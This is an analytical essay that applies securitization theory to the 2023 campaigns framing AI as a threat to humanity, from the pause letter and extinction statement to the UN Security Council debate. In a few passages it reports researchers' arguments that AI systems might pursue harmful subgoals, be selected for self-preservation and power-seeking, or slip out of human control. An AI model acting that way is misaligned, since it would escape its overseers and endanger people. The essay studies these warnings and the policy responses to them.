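# Attempts in 2023 to frame AI as a threat to all of humanity, and how audiences received them

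## What it means to frame something as a threat to all humanity

In 2023, scientists, heads of AI companies, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the British government described advanced artificial intelligence as a danger to all of humanity. Many of them spoke of existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The warnings began in March with an open letter asking for a pause in AI training. They peaked in November, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

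Scholars disagree about how to interpret the 2023 attempts to frame AI as a threat to all of humanity. Much of their vocabulary comes from securitization theory, a branch of international relations. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures beyond normal politics.

Scholars who use the theory leave aside whether the threat is real. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens its survey of the field with George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. The securitization succeeded even though the weapons did not exist. A real danger can also fail to alarm anyone. Whether governments were alarmed by the 2023 warnings about AI is therefore not evidence of whether the warnings were right.

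### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others began to develop the theory in the late 1980s, and colleagues call them the Copenhagen School after the city where they worked. The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Security studies had dealt mostly with armies and states, and a number of critics wanted to add the environment, poverty and gender equality. According to Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023), Wæver thought these critics had not considered how the language of security, with its "us" and "them", would affect the politics of those fields. The Copenhagen scholars therefore studied the language itself. In their view, a leader who calls something a security problem performs an act, much as a person does by making a promise.

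A speech from outside the AI debate illustrates the parts of securitization. On 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a two-week lockdown on live television. Frederiksen was the securitizing actor, the person who makes the threat claim. The coronavirus was the threat. The referent objects, the things the speaker says are in danger, were Danish citizens, the health service and the welfare state. The audience, those whose acceptance the speaker needs, was a public that had to stay at home and a parliament that had to change the law. Extraordinary measures are actions that break the ordinary rules of politics and that the speaker justifies by citing the threat. Closing a country's schools by announcement is a fair example.

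The speech was a securitizing move, which becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. Denmark's parliament rushed through an amendment to the epidemics law the next day, and most people stayed at home. *Translations of Security* (Berling, Gad and colleagues, 2022) opens with this scene and says that some would call it a classic securitization, but that the label is too simple. Health officials, a doctor, a diplomat and the head of the national police stood at lecterns beside Frederiksen. Each had to turn the message into instructions for a different part of society, and much of a threat claim's effect comes from that later work.

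Calling a securitization successful does not imply approval. Most scholars in this tradition distrust the process because it moves decisions from legislatures to executives and security agencies. Wæver warned early on that states may use it to expand their power without good reason. If a speaker fails to securitize an issue, it may remain in ordinary democratic politics, which could be the better place for it.

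### Humanity as the referent object

Most securitizing moves present a nation as threatened, usually by a rival. This is called national securitization. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) revisited their theory because it covered so little above that scale. They proposed the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of the state, where one large threat claim brings together many smaller ones. The AI warnings of 2023 were attempts at macrosecuritization with humanity as the referent object.

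Buzan and Wæver's leading example is the Cold War. From the late 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union each claimed to defend a way of life fit for all mankind. Their allies learned to describe local conflicts, such as a colonial war or a dockers' strike, as part of the larger struggle against communism or imperialism. This framing lasted about forty years. Each bloc could claim to speak for humanity while naming the other as the threat, an advantage that the AI warnings lack.

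In the same decades, Bertrand Russell, Günther Anders and other writers argued that nuclear weapons endangered human civilization, whoever owned them. Hobson and Corry count these "nuclear realists" among the early thinkers on catastrophe and technology. The AI warnings resemble Russell's argument far more than the rivalry between the blocs, because they described a technology that endangered even the people building it.

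Humanity is a weak referent object, partly because it has no outside enemy. A securitizing actor can in principle name anything as the referent object, or the thing in danger, but Buzan and Wæver found that in practice mid-sized groups, such as states, have been "the most amenable to securitisation as durable referent-objects". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to the fact that a state or a civilization faces a more definite "other", and the contrast strengthens its members' sense of who they are. An AI system beyond human control might one day be such an outsider for humanity, but in 2023 that system was still a forecast.

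No one has the authority to govern humanity as a whole. As Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen could close the country's schools after addressing the nation, but a scientist who warns all of humanity has no such power. Even the UN Secretary-General depends on member states to act. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that macrosecuritization requires agreement among the major powers, and Nathan Sears argues that rivalry among those powers is the main reason earlier attempts failed. The COVID-19 pandemic showed the problem on a small scale. The World Health Organization declared the pandemic on the day of Frederiksen's speech, and the virus threatened every country, yet governments shut their borders and outbid one another for masks.

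Hobson and Corry point out that people who claimed to speak for "humanity" or "civilization" in the past often excluded some human beings, and they fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of the species. This concern is relevant to 2023, when several of the people who warned on humanity's behalf ran the companies building AI.

National securitization can serve the same ends as securitization on behalf of all humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of biological weapons. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world became somewhat safer. On their account, states first gave up their programmes for national reasons and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. Similarly, a government that makes AI companies guard their models against foreign spies may also keep those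 models from terrorists. The two kinds of securitization conflict when a government decides that the main danger is a rival developing advanced AI first, because the sensible response is then to race.

### Threats, risks and ordinary policy

A speaker can take a danger very seriously without asking for emergency action. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, found the Copenhagen model a poor fit for much of climate politics. Corry uses the term "riskification" for framing an issue as a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which calls for precaution and long-term management. For example, soldiers who pile sandbags on a dyke tonight are defending a town against a threat, while a council that bans building on low ground for the next fifty years is managing a risk, which is work with no end point. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk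 governance*, add that a threat has an identifiable source and a time frame, whereas a risk may have many sources and an uncertain date.

Most public issues involve neither. Politicization here means treating an issue as normal politics, to be measured, bargained over and traded off against other goods. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) use education policy as their model example in *Variations of riskification*. Floyd sets a stricter condition in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, where debate is not enough and an issue is politicized only once concrete, ordinary measures are in place.

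*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) compared how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later adapted its three-way distinction for AI. The distinction is given below in slightly plainer words.

| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar: how speakers describe the issue | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could bring harm to something people can govern | Something people can measure, adapt and change |
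| Political imperative: what they want done | Defend it against an outside threat | Govern it better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit, weighed against other goods |
| Effects: what the description justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises with other goals |

Real cases can combine the language of one category with the policies of another. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (Methmann and Rothe, 2012) found that speakers on climate change often used images of apocalypse, but that the response was mostly risk management and rarely extraordinary measures. Rhinard and colleagues found something like the opposite mismatch, a risk-oriented form of securitization that officials presented as business as usual. Classifying the events of 2023 therefore requires examining the speeches and the policies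 separately.

Scholars also disagree about whether riskification is a form of securitization. Corry treats it as a distinct process. Rhinard and colleagues write of "risk-oriented" securitization, and Barquet and colleagues place riskification on a single scale between normal policymaking and classical securitization. If a government responded to warnings of extinction by setting up an office to test AI models, that would count as mild securitization on the single scale, so the warnings would have partly worked. On Corry's view, it would be a different process from securitization.

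Even the Danish lockdown can be classified in more than one way. Morsut and Engen class lockdowns and compulsory masks as riskification because authorities explained them openly and the public found them legitimate. That seems strained, since public acceptance is part of securitization too, and an order to shut a country for two weeks looks much more like emergency defence than long-term management. The later years of testing and vaccination fit Corry's idea of riskification better.

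Riskification sounds gentler, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk management for AI because it favours lasting cooperation. Barquet and colleagues are less comfortable with it, because technical experts can manage risks out of public view and officials who see danger everywhere may end up justifying wide controls over everyone. Hobson and Corry have a similar fear about existential risk in particular, that combining the urgency of a threat with the open-endedness of a risk could let security measures spread without any obvious stopping point.

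### When has a securitizing move succeeded?

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde give more than one account of what counts as securitization, and Floyd (2016) compares the passages in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*. In one, they include emergency action and rule-breaking in the definition. In another, they say that nobody need adopt an emergency measure, as long as the argument resonates enough to make one possible. Elsewhere they say that the audience decides. Floyd's best reconstruction has three stages: the speech is a securitizing move, acceptance by the audience makes it a securitization, and extraordinary measures make it a "successful" one.

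The difference matters little when everything happens at once, as it did in Denmark, but a great deal when a government signs a text agreeing that a danger is grave and then carries on much as before.

Audience acceptance is hard to observe. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that there is no standard for measuring "resonance", so two researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same speech. A speaker may also have several audiences. Balzacq and colleagues cite Mark Salter, who separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker. They also discuss Paul Roe's study of the Iraq war, which distinguishes moral support from formal support. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. For that reason they advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", the one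 whose consent empowers somebody to act. For Blair it was the House of Commons. For a warning addressed to all humanity, the candidates include the UN Security Council, the governments of the United States and China, and national legislatures, and a scholar's choice among them can determine whether the warning is judged to have been accepted.

Measures are better documented, but someone has to decide which ones count as extraordinary. The Copenhagen scholars had in mind an executive that breaks free of the rules. Floyd argues that liberal democracies seldom work that way even in a crisis, and pass a law instead. Floyd therefore counts three things as exceptional in such countries: new laws that would be acceptable only because of the threat, new emergency powers, and the use of existing security agencies or emergency legislation on a problem they have not handled before. Anything a government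 can do under its existing, non-emergency law is ordinary. This standard is easier to meet than martial law, but much routine technology regulation would still not meet it.

Floyd draws that line but denies that success should depend on it. Under Floyd's test, a securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under its instructions then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The action need not be dramatic. Requiring a justification is meant to exclude policies that a government would have adopted anyway. Floyd drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential.

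Under Floyd's test, only people who can act on a threat, or order others to act, are securitizing actors. Everyone else makes what Floyd calls a securitizing request. The scientists who signed open letters in 2023 would therefore be petitioners, while a prime minister who warned of AI and then set up an institute to deal with it could have completed a securitization without persuading anybody. The more usual definition, under which the scientists made securitizing moves and governments were among their audiences, fits a campaign of persuasion better. Floyd's approach is still useful because scholars who apply it must trace how a warning led to a policy.

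Floyd argues for the change mainly on the grounds that scholars should not impose their own idea of security on the people who practise it. When Jef Huysmans made a similar proposal, Wæver asked, roughly, how an analyst could recognise security if it has no fixed form. The objection has force. If any modest policy with a security label is enough, almost every warning that a government repeats will count as a success, whereas hardly any will if success requires breaking rules.

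### The events of 2023 in order

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 1 May: News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has left Google and wants to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
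- 24 May: The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government acknowledges "existential" risk from AI for the first time.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 7 June: The British government announces that it will host a global summit on AI safety.
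- 12 June: UN Secretary-General António Guterres voices support for an international AI agency.
- 18 July: The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI, with Britain in the chair.
- 21 July: Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 18 October: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 26 October: Guterres launches a UN advisory body on AI, and Sunak gives a speech on the technology's risks.
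- 30 October: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit and issue the Bletchley Declaration on "frontier AI", its term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

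## Who called AI a threat to humanity in 2023, and their case

Two non-profits wrote much of the language used in the 2023 warnings: the Future of Life Institute in its March letter, and the Center for AI Safety in its 30 May statement. Between June and November, the UN Secretary-General, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister each repeated the warnings but added their own reservations.

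### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

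The signers mainly argued that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to believe that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Aircraft makers already worked under a rule of this kind in March 2023, but AI developers did not. The signers wrote that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind them grew. The signers quoted this statement, agreed with it, and said that point was "now".

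In the letter, which does not use the word "extinction", the signers asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilization. Two of those four worries don't involve superhuman machines, which may be why the list of signers is so mixed. It includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Three DeepMind researchers are among the prominent names, but Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people at the leading AI companies signed.

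The Future of Life Institute's staff had drafted the open letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profits. Nine days after the letter, the staff answered objections in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wrote that the pause would affect only a handful of developers and leave existing products on sale, and that regulators could define it by the amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers consider a good proxy for a model's power. To people who feared that other countries would catch up, they replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they cannot control.

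The institute admitted that six months was also too short for the reforms the letter proposed, such as new regulators, audits and liability rules. It hoped that the companies would use the time to coordinate and that the proposal would "channel the political will" for the reforms. Its main precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted their own experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on which ones to prohibit and how to do the others safely. Most signers of the letter, however, were asking other people to stop their work.

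A government moratorium on training AI models would probably meet Floyd's standard for an exceptional measure, since a legislature would accept such a law only because of the threat. The officials who took up the warnings later in the year did not ask for anything as drastic.

### One sentence on extinction

In the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, signers declared, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

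The center explained the statement's purpose in a preamble more than twice as long. Many people were discussing AI's risks, it wrote, but experts could find it difficult to talk about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to open up that discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows and that everyone knows the others know. A researcher who feared extinction might have kept quiet for years because colleagues seemed to find the idea absurd, while some of those colleagues shared the fear and kept quiet for the same reason. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. A post announcing it on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement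 on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers initially signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were listed first, followed by the heads of three competing companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, nor did any other Meta leader. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The center confirmed each name by email or in person. Pranksters had added false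 names to the pause letter in March after it leaked early.

Rival executives and academics could sign the same sentence largely because it contains so little. Hendrycks said the center had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message and divided people who agreed about the danger. Bengio and Altman, for example, disagreed about policy, but neither had to give anything up to sign in May. Bengio had signed the March letter and wanted to forbid AI systems from acting in the real world for the time being. Altman, whose company had made the model that the letter set as the limit, preferred government licences and an international agency.

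Signing was also much less risky. A company that paused alone would have fallen behind, but a company head could sign the sentence without losing ground to competitors, two of whom also signed. The center had shown the text to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, before it reached the companies, so executives who signed alongside him were unlikely to be dismissed as cranks.

The statement's drawback is that a government can agree with all of it and change nothing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it does not explain what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do it. In terms of securitization theory, the signers claimed the gravest kind of threat but proposed no extraordinary measure, asking only that the threat be made a priority. The signatures are good evidence that many leading experts took the risk of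 extinction seriously, but not that they agreed on how likely it was or what to do about it.

The sentence lists AI beside nuclear war as a priority, but leaves open whether the two dangers are equally large. The center soon made a stronger claim in its press release. The headline described the risk from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks asked in the release for "the same level of effort" that the world had devoted to preventing nuclear war.

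### The reasoning behind the sentence

Signers explained elsewhere why they thought AI could endanger everyone, partly by pointing to the speed of progress. In its newsletter the following week, the Center for AI Safety quoted Hinton, who had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and no longer thought so. The newsletter also gave a rough estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over thirty years, which is about as many as Google had used to train PaLM, its largest language model. The center conceded that passing this mark did not guarantee new abilities, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Its other evidence was that AI had begun to speed up work on AI. One study had found that programmers finished tasks 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that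 a human-level system able to build a better one could rapidly surpass people.

DW reported that Bengio expected AI systems to move before long from pursuing goals in games such as chess to pursuing them in the real world. He described four ways this could lead to harm, only the first of which involves anyone intending it. A malicious person could give a system a destructive goal. A well-meaning person could specify a goal so badly that the system misunderstood it. A system could adopt intermediate goals that served the original one but caused too much harm. Finally, something like evolutionary pressure could favour systems that behaved selfishly in order to survive.

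Hendrycks made the evolutionary point in more detail, arguing that natural selection applies to any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI models fit that description, he argued, because developers copy what succeeds. Competing companies have reason to prefer models that replace workers over models that assist them, and models inclined to preserve themselves or seek power would also have an advantage. On this view, ordinary competition could lead to people losing control even if nobody wanted that.

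The researcher Katja Grace took a more hopeful view of the same competition in an article that the newsletter summarised. She compared AI companies to a crowd standing on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown, so even a selfish person should walk carefully. If Grace is right, the companies are not trapped in a race and would serve their own interests by slowing down. The center noted that not all of them were doing so, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had celebrated the idea of an AI race.

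These arguments do not require extinction to be likely. Hendrycks compared AI to pandemics, which few people worried about before COVID-19, and argued that it was "not too early" to set up institutions. The argument is strongest as a case for precaution and weaker on how a system with harmful goals would end up killing everyone. Roose observed that researchers sometimes did not explain how the worst outcomes would happen.

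### Guterres on future and present dangers

António Guterres took up the warning on 12 June, two weeks after the statement, at a press conference about online disinformation. In the *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he said the alarm bells about AI were loudest "from the developers who designed it". He said these experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with" nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. His wording is closer to the headline of the center's press release than to the sentence people had signed.

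But Guterres went on to warn in the same speech that the arrival of generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing, and he ended four consecutive sentences about hate and lies online with the word "now". Most of the proposals that followed, including a voluntary code of conduct for governments and platforms, concerned social media.

According to China Daily (2023), Guterres did support one large proposal that day, an AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) traced the proposal to AI executives, and Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had published a version of it in May. Guterres had thus taken both the warning and the proposed remedy from the industry.

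When Guterres mentioned existential risks to the Security Council in July, he again cited AI's creators. He did not cite them at the General Assembly on 19 September. In the United Nations' *Address to the General Assembly* (2023), he listed "existential threats – from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies" as dangers that "we" confront, and said generative AI might lead humanity "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". This was the closest he came to making an existential claim of his own, but "disruptive technologies" is a broad phrase, and in the same speech he called the overheating planet the most immediate threat to the future. He discussed AI under the heading of human rights and soon turned to harms that "are here", such as surveillance and hate speech. He offered to host talks on a possible global body and promised an advisory panel, leaving the decision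 to member states.

Guterres had stopped using the word "existential" by the Bletchley summit. The *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the possibility that people "could lose control" of AI alongside crime, terrorism and damage to the reliability of information. Guterres gave more attention to inequality. He cited a report in which no African country ranked among the fifty best prepared for AI, and said of the growing gap, "This is not a risk; it's a reality." He called for global oversight based on the UN Charter, which suits an organisation of 193 states, most of which have no advanced AI industry to restrain.

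### Von der Leyen and Sunak quote the statement

On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union address. She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology.

Most of von der Leyen's programme was already Commission policy. She asked Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act, a law that was well under way before the statement appeared. She also wanted minimum global standards and a scientific panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. In the same passage she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train models. She presented AI as a technology to be both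 regulated and encouraged, which might have seemed odd to an audience that took the extinction warning literally.

Within days of the statement's release, Rishi Sunak wrote on Twitter that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. He responded more fully on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists could use it, and that criminals could exploit it for fraud and cyber-attacks. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted the center's sentence.

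Sunak immediately qualified his warning, saying that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this risk and that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious if the danger did materialise, and because many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves warning about it. This argument from uncertainty does not depend on the signers of the statement being right.

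Sunak announced a government institute to test new AI models, proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC, and hoped to agree the first international statement on AI's risks at Bletchley. He did not plan new legislation, asking how a government could write sensible laws for a technology it did not yet fully understand. The signers of the March letter also thought AI was poorly understood, but they concluded that developers should stop until they understood more. Both positions are coherent, but a pause makes companies wait, while delaying legislation leaves the public exposed to the risks in the meantime.

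### Who claimed extinction and who reported it

| Speaker and date | Referent object | Threat | Measure requested | Audience addressed | Extinction or existential threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 22 March | Society and humanity | Loss of control; also propaganda and lost jobs | Six-month pause, by moratorium if necessary; new regulators | AI companies, then governments | No mention of extinction |
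| Center for AI Safety, 30 May | Humanity | Extinction | None beyond making it "a global priority" | Unspecified; in practice experts, governments and the public | Claimed in the signers' own voice |
| Guterres, 12 June | Humanity; democracy and human rights | AI, according to its makers; online hate and lies | Agency inspired by the IAEA; code of conduct for platforms | Press, governments and technology companies | Reported |
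| von der Leyen, 13 September | Humanity | Extinction, in the signers' words | AI Act, scientific panel, minimum global standards | European Parliament and partner countries | Reported |
| Guterres at the United Nations General Assembly, 19 September | The world; human rights | Technology beyond control; present digital abuses | Digital compact; talks on a global body | Member states | "Existential" in his own voice, for technology in general |
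| Sunak, 26 October | The British people and humanity | Weapons, terrorism and crime; loss of control in extreme cases | Testing institute, expert panel, shared statement on risks | British public, companies and summit guests | Reported, with doubts |
| Guterres, 2 November | People everywhere, especially in poorer countries | Misuse, loss of control, inequality | Global oversight through the UN | Governments and companies at Bletchley | No mention |

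Only the signers of the May statement claimed in their own voice that AI could cause extinction. Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the statement, and Guterres paraphrased it in June. A researcher who counted every speech containing the warning would therefore count the same 22-word statement several times and might mistake repetition for independent agreement.

Officials' reporting of the warning still matters because they were both audience and speakers. Sunak was part of the audience for the center's statement, then a securitizing actor before the British public. A leader who quotes a warning brings it to a much larger audience without having to vouch for it, and can later retreat by attributing it to the experts. Sunak did this in the same speech. The claim was therefore starkest among people with no power to impose measures, and became more qualified as it reached people with some.

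### Warnings from the people building AI

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei warned about a technology that their own companies were racing to build, a position that Roose called "unusual". People who frame something as a security threat are usually warning about what others are doing.

The most charitable explanation is competition. The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would have liked a pause but felt pressure to continue, and that a commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. A company head who expects somebody to build advanced AI anyway can, without contradiction, stay in the race and ask for rules that bind everyone. Altman's conduct partly fits this explanation. In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong", asked for government intervention and supported licensing. But he also threatened, as DW recalled, to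 withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the draft AI Act, before partly retracting the threat. Critics suspected a commercial motive, but that would not explain the many academics on the list, or Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely.

Whatever their motives, the developers gave the warning much of its authority. Guterres and Sunak both stressed that the alarm came from them. Governments were therefore relying on the industry to tell them about a danger it was creating. Sunak recognized this problem and said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", which was the main argument for a government testing institute. The March signers had objected more broadly to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Two months later, three of those leaders were near the top of the center's list of signatories, and the sentence they signed did not propose taking any decisions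 away from them.

Leading signatories have since made more specific requests. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). His request was much closer to the March 2023 letter than to the sentence he had signed. Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026) reported that Altman had suggested in an interview that the companies might soon agree on a coordinated safety plan. Later that month, Amodei and Altman urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked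 what they stood to gain.

Hinton and Bengio also joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). In October the two were among 400 scientists who called for an international regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

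## How governments answered in the UN Security Council

On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the UN Security Council discussed AI for the first time. Britain, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, had chosen the subject. No other audience for the warnings had comparable legal powers. The Council can declare something a threat to international peace, then order measures that bind every state. A resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

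The Security Council can recognise non-military threats to international peace and security. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a survey by Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council, cites a 2014 resolution in which members called the Ebola outbreak in Africa such a threat. In 2020 they described COVID-19 as likely to endanger peace. A similar finding on AI would have been clear evidence that governments accepted the warnings.

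Nobody asked the Security Council for a decision. The members talked for a little over two hours and adjourned without adopting anything. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Council on his own initiative, but Guterres did not use that right. Since there was no proposal to reject, the lack of a decision is weak evidence of what governments thought. Their speeches are better evidence, and the UN published them in a verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

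### What the three briefers claimed and asked for

Guterres spoke first, mostly about dangers that did not require superhuman machines, such as terrorism, cyberattacks and disinformation. As in June, he credited the gravest warning to others, saying that AI's creators had warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". But he himself said that anyone who failed to act on those risks would be neglecting a duty to present and future generations. He also argued that the UN Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" gave the organisation a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, including AI.

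Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI. He named as models the IAEA, the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Their work ranges from inspecting nuclear sites to summarising research, so a government could support a new entity without agreeing to inspections. Guterres himself said the nuclear comparison was difficult because AI tools, unlike uranium, can cross borders almost without trace. His firmest requests were for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control, and for agreement that people would always control nuclear weapons.

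The second briefer was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement in May, but Clark did not mention extinction. He traced the threat to AI systems' potential for misuse and their unpredictability. A system that helps scientists understand biology might also help someone build a biological weapon. Developers do not understand their own systems well, and he compared them to people building engines without knowing the science of combustion. Some faults therefore appear only after release.

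Clark was also worried about the power of companies like his own. He asked the diplomats to think of AI as a form of labour that a few firms sell and that gets cheaper and more capable over time. Those firms, he said, would gain great political influence. He proposed testing as the remedy, because governments had no agreed way to test the most advanced models and so depended on what companies told them. Clark, who spoke shortly after Guterres had endorsed a fairly ambitious policy idea, said that any approach that began with "grand policy ideas" and no means of measurement would fail.

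Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the March letter, was the only person at the meeting to speak of human extinction. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that "both near-term and long-term AI" carried that risk. He did not think existing systems were truly intelligent, and he described generative AI as information-processing tools with no real understanding. He saw this lack of understanding as part of the problem, because AI could exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what people mean by "humans, death and life". On the long-term risk, he said that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades.

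Zeng did not explain how exploiting human weaknesses would kill everyone. Like the May statement, his remarks combined a warning of human extinction with a very modest request. He suggested that the Council consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security, who could study near-term and long-term problems and advise members.

### Britain leaves out the word "existential"

James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and then spoke for his government. His government had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI in May, but Cleverly did not use the word. The closest he came was to say that AI companies would need to work with governments to "minimize the risks to humanity". He spoke about strategic stability, disinformation and the "reckless quest" for weapons of mass destruction, and said the gains for humankind were surely immense. He also mentioned the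 AI safety summit that Britain would host in the autumn.

Cleverly gave no reason for the omission. He said he wanted the widest possible coalition, and may have judged that talk of extinction would put some governments off. Britain was the government best placed to make the securitizing move in the chamber, but it did not, so other members could respond fully to Britain without taking a position on whether AI might kill everyone, and most did.

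### Mozambique, Ecuador and Albania on the gravest warnings

No member state used the word "extinction". Two used "existential", and they meant different things by it.

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister came closest to accepting the warning. He said that fears of losing control over AI were warranted, that some models already exceeded their creators' understanding, and that catastrophic outcomes were possible. He proposed an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor AI "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk, and no other member tied that risk to a particular measure.

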